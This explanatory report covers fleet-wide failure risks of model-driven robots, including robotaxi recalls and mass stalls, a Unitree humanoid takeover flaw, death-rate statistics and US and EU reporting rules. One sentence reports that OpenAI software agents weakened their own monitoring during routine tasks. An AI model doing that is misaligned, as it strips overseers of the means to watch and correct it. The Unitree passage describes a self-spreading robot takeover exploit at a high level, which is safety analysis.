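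The Waymo recalls don't show that an update introduced any of these faults, but a bad update would reach the same machines. How far this precedent applies to robots depends on who controls their updates. Waymo owns its cars and can change all of them at once. Factories that buy robots may delay updates or test them first, which slows both the spread of new faults and the repair of old ones.

In a fenced cell with a separate safety controller, a faulty model would mostly cause dropped parts and jams. These could still be dangerous because workers enter the cell to clear them. If an update doubled the number of jams at a thousand sites, it would also roughly double the number of these non-routine entries.

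### When the whole fleet stops

On 31 March 2026, more than a hundred robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu froze in Wuhan, some of them on elevated roads, and trapped passengers for up to two hours. *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) also describes a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 that knocked out the traffic lights. Cars from Waymo's fleet of 800 to 1,000 then blocked roads and got in the way of emergency vehicles.

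*Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (Caixin Global, 2026) says that Wuhan police reported no injuries and suspected a system failure. But *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that videos appeared to show other vehicles hitting some of the stalled cars from behind. Stopping in a fast lane is unsafe, even though the same response would be safe in a car park.

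In San Francisco, the shared cause was outside the cars, so testing the software for internal faults might not have revealed the problem. A power cut or a lost network connection could likewise affect every robot in a warehouse at once. Fixed arms would stop, but a fleet of early Digits could have fallen over together. Agility's later controlled stop should prevent this, provided it works on every robot at the same time and in any posture.

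### Carrying out an instruction in a harmful way

Unlike a robot that repeats a stored program, a model-driven robot can misunderstand an instruction. If told to clear an aisle, it might carry away the barrier around an open pit, and someone could fall in an hour later, when the robot is at the other end of the building.

No injury of this kind seems to be well documented so far. The motorway recall is the closest precedent on the road. According to the NHTSA report, the cars entered the construction zones partly because the software was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", a sensible goal that it gave too much weight. Gioino describes another partial precedent, in which a Waymo car drove into a crime scene in Los Angeles and couldn't follow a police officer's directions to leave.

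These cases apply only partly to general-purpose robots. A robotaxi has one job, which engineers can define in detail, while a general-purpose robot may receive instructions that nobody anticipated. OpenAI's software agents, which weakened their own monitoring during routine tasks, are closer in that respect, but they had no bodies. Tests of whether models recognise danger usually present one request at a time, but a manager could send the same harmless-sounding instruction to 500 robots. If the model misread it, all 500 might make the same mistake.

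### Control by outsiders

In September 2025, security researchers disclosed a flaw in the wireless set-up of several Unitree robots, including the G1 and H1 humanoids. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reports that a nearby attacker could take complete control of a robot. That robot could then take over others within radio range without further human help.

This was a research finding rather than an attack. It shows that outsiders could gain control of the robots, but not that they could hurt many people. The flaw is still a strong precedent because it affected humanoids that companies already sell. Radio range limits how fast such an attack could spread between buildings, but it offers little protection inside a warehouse where robots work side by side.

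An attack differs from a software fault because the attacker can choose when it happens. A random failure usually happens when nobody is in the way, whereas an intruder who can see through the robot's cameras could wait until someone is. Failure rates measured during normal operation are therefore of little use for estimating the danger from an attack.

The best protection is a safety controller that accepts no commands from the network and whose settings nobody can change remotely. An intruder could then move the robot only within the controller's limits on speed and force. If the controller receives software updates over the same connection as the model, one intrusion could compromise both.

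### Could it become a catastrophe?

A catastrophe here means a single fault or attack that kills at least 100 people within a few days. Robots have never come close to this. Layne found a total of 41 robot deaths in the United States over 26 years.

The case for taking the risk seriously is that a larger fleet puts more people within reach of a robot, and a shared cause can affect all of them at once. Recorded Future (2026), a security company, warns that weaknesses in today's robots will "scale massively" once humanoids become part of critical work. It advises companies to plan how they would operate if they had to take a whole fleet offline. Recorded Future has an interest in the warning because it sells security services, but the Unitree flaw supports the warning. Wang argues that system-wide failures may be a bigger challenge for robotaxi operators than isolated accidents, although that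 argument is partly about profitability.

A fleet with an excellent average safety record can still have many serious accidents in one day. Gioino reports that Tony Han, founder of the robotaxi company WeRide, told a conference that autonomous vehicles will probably never be completely safe but will be ten times safer than human drivers within a decade. Even if Han is right about the average, such a day remains possible. Michael Bearman's case for an independent safety layer is a better answer, because fixed limits on each robot would contain a fault in the shared model.

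There are also physical reasons to expect fewer deaths. A humanoid is strong enough to kill someone, but it has to reach its victims one at a time. Most people walk faster than the minimum speed in China's new standard, so they could get away from a robot moving at that speed. Most of the harm would happen in the first few seconds, or to people who can't leave, such as hospital patients.

Batteries limit how long an incident can last. A robot with a two-kilowatt-hour battery that draws 500 watts runs for four hours, unless it can recharge itself. Four hours is short for a machine that nobody can stop, but far too long to protect people next to it. Locked doors and stairs also keep many robots away from people, but this protection weakens as companies move robots from closed workplaces into hospitals and homes.

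By a rough calculation, a fleet would need about 200,000 robots for a shared fault to kill 100 people. This assumes that the fault makes every robot perform one dangerous movement, that one robot in 100 has somebody in the way, and that one in 20 of the people hit dies. That is one death for every 2,000 robots, so a fleet of 10,000 would kill five people. These proportions are guesses, but today's humanoid deployments are small. Agility, for example, has nine customer sites.

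Staged deployment, in which a company installs an update on a few robots first, could reduce the danger further. Suppose an update causes one dangerous movement in 1,000 hours and one such movement in 100 hits somebody. Over three days, it would have these effects:

| Robots with the update | Dangerous movements | People hit |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 720 | 7 |
| 100 | 7 | 0.07 |

With 100 robots, the company would have about seven warnings and would probably not have hurt anyone. But the warnings help only if someone records and investigates movements that hit nobody. A short trial is also bad at revealing faults that appear only in rare conditions. Three days of testing in dry weather would not have shown how Waymo's cars behave on flooded roads, and an intruder can wait until the trial is over.

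Indirect harm could kill more people than blows and falls. A fleet that handles chemicals could release them in several places, and a hospital that depends on robots to deliver medicines could fail to get them to patients if the robots all stopped. These outcomes depend more on what companies let the robots do than on how strong the robots are.

For now, shared failures are a serious safety problem but not a catastrophic risk. That would change if hundreds of thousands of robots worked close to people, ran the same model, received updates at the same time and had no independent limits. The following forecasts for the period to the end of 2030 are judgements and not calculations:

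| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| A recall or official safety notice covers at least 1,000 model-driven robots because of one software fault | 75% |
| One shared fault or attack seriously injures at least ten people | 5% |
| One shared fault or attack kills at least 100 people | Less than 0.5% |

### What a clean record could prove

If a fleet runs for many hours without killing anyone, its death rate is probably low, but the number of hours limits how low we can show it to be. If deaths happen independently and at a constant rate of *r* per hour, the chance of no deaths in *N* hours is e^(−*rN*), which falls to 5 per cent when *rN* is about 3. So after *N* hours without a death, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is about 3/*N*. Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it when a side effect never appears in a drug trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of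 investigating safety signals* explains.

The average risk of dying at work is an obvious benchmark. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *National Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries in 2024* (2026) gives a rate of 3.3 deaths per 100,000 full-time workers. At 2,000 hours of work a year, that is 3.3 deaths in 200 million hours. To show that robots cause deaths at a lower rate, a company would need about 180 million robot-hours without a death, for example from 45,000 robots working 4,000 hours each in a year. Agility's 65,000 hours are about 1/2,800 of that.

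The comparison is only illustrative, because the two rates measure different things. The census counts every kind of death at work. Transport accounted for 38.2 per cent of the 5,070 deaths in 2024, and 410 were overdoses. Only 213 people died because running powered equipment struck, caught or crushed them. A robot's risk adds to the other risks of the job. And an hour of robot operation isn't the same as an hour of human exposure, since there may be five people near the robot or none.

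Stricter benchmarks require far more hours:

| Death rate to beat | Hours without a death | Robots working 4,000 hours in one year |
|---|---|---|
| All deaths at work (3.3 per 100,000 workers) | 180 million | 45,000 |
| Older robots (0.6 per 100,000 robots a year) | 2 billion | 500,000 |
| Deaths from running equipment (0.14 per 100,000 workers) | 4.3 billion | 1.1 million |

The second row uses the earlier estimate for American factory robots and assumes that they also ran for 4,000 hours a year. If they did, a model-driven robot could have a lower death rate than the average for all work and still be about ten times as deadly as the robots it replaced.

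A safe fleet can also fail the test. If the robots' true death rate were half the average for all work, the chance of working 180 million hours without a death would be only 22 per cent. After one death, the fleet would need about 290 million hours in total to pass. A single death is therefore weak evidence that a large fleet is unusually dangerous, although its cause may reveal a fault that every robot shares.

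The rule also doesn't account for how thoroughly anyone looked for harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, warns that finding no harmful events does not prove a treatment harmless, and says to consider how thoroughly the researchers searched, how many patients they studied and for how long. Companies rarely overlook a death, but national statistics may not identify the machine as a robot. The hours counted should also be those in which people were exposed to the danger. If people service the robots during 1 per cent of the 180 million hours, the clean record includes only 1.8 million hours of servicing, and the upper bound for that work is 100 times as high.

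The most serious limitation is the assumption that robots fail independently. If all 45,000 robots share a model, a year of operation is 180 million hours of evidence about ordinary accidents but only one year of evidence about a failure of the whole fleet. The same rule then gives an upper bound of three fleet-wide failures a year. To show that such failures happen less than once in ten years, the company would need 30 years without one, and it would probably have replaced the model many times by then. Companies therefore need to test deliberately for shared faults and limit how many robots any one fault can affect.

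### Who has to report what

Regulators can discover a shared fault only if someone connects the incidents. In the United States, an employer must tell OSHA about a death or severe injury at work. If robots running the same model injure five people at five companies, OSHA may receive five separate reports that don't mention the model or its software version.

The rules for automated vehicles put the duty to report crashes on companies that know the software. NHTSA's Standing General Order requires manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes of driverless cars and of cars with advanced driver assistance. The order applies if the system was running within 30 seconds before the crash and the crash had one of several consequences, such as a death, a trip to hospital or an airbag deployment, according to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes*. The current version took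 effect in June 2025. For cars with driver assistance, it no longer requires companies to report a crash merely because the car was towed away, according to Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*.

Waymo's recall report on the motorway fault describes no crash, so crash reports alone would not have revealed the fault. Waymo described it under separate recall rules, which apply to defects whether or not they have hurt anyone. Robots have no similar rules to supplement OSHA's injury reports.

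The European Union's Machinery Regulation comes closer. From 20 January 2027, a manufacturer with reason to believe that one of its machines does not comply must correct, withdraw or recall it. If the machine also endangers people, the manufacturer must immediately inform the national authorities.

| | US workplace robots | US automated vehicles | Machinery in the EU from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
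| Who reports | Employer | Manufacturer or operator | Manufacturer |
| Main trigger | Death or severe injury | Serious crash or safety defect | Dangerous machine that breaks the rules |
| Must they report a fault that has hurt nobody? | No | Yes, under recall rules | Yes, if it meets that test |

The Machinery Regulation also addresses several of the new failures. Control systems must withstand foreseeable attacks by outsiders, and the machine must record changes to its safety software. Two other requirements are difficult for balancing robots to meet. Losing a network connection must not create a hazard, and an emergency stop must not create additional risks.

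Machines with "self-evolving behaviour" must not act beyond their "defined task and movement space". This rule suits a robot that sorts brackets in one cell, but a manufacturer could define a general-purpose robot's task so broadly that the rule hardly restricts it. A manufacturer might also argue that a model that stops learning before delivery isn't self-evolving.

The regulation provides for a supervisor of autonomous mobile machines who receives alerts and can stop or restart the machines remotely, according to CEMA's *The new Machinery Regulation is published*, a summary from the farm machinery industry. Remote stopping is useful, but restarting a machine remotely carries the same risk as pressing a reset button without seeing the whole cell.

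More specific duties for AI in machinery must apply in the European Union by 2 August 2028. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which the EU adopted in July 2026, moved the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machinery out of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. The European Commission must now add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, including monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. KAN, the German workplace standards body, reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the change came at short notice and had long been contentious.

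*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) says the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. It was published by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace safety in Europe. If the Commission uses all the time it has, manufacturers will sell robots under the new machinery rules for about 18 months before the AI-specific duty to report serious incidents applies.
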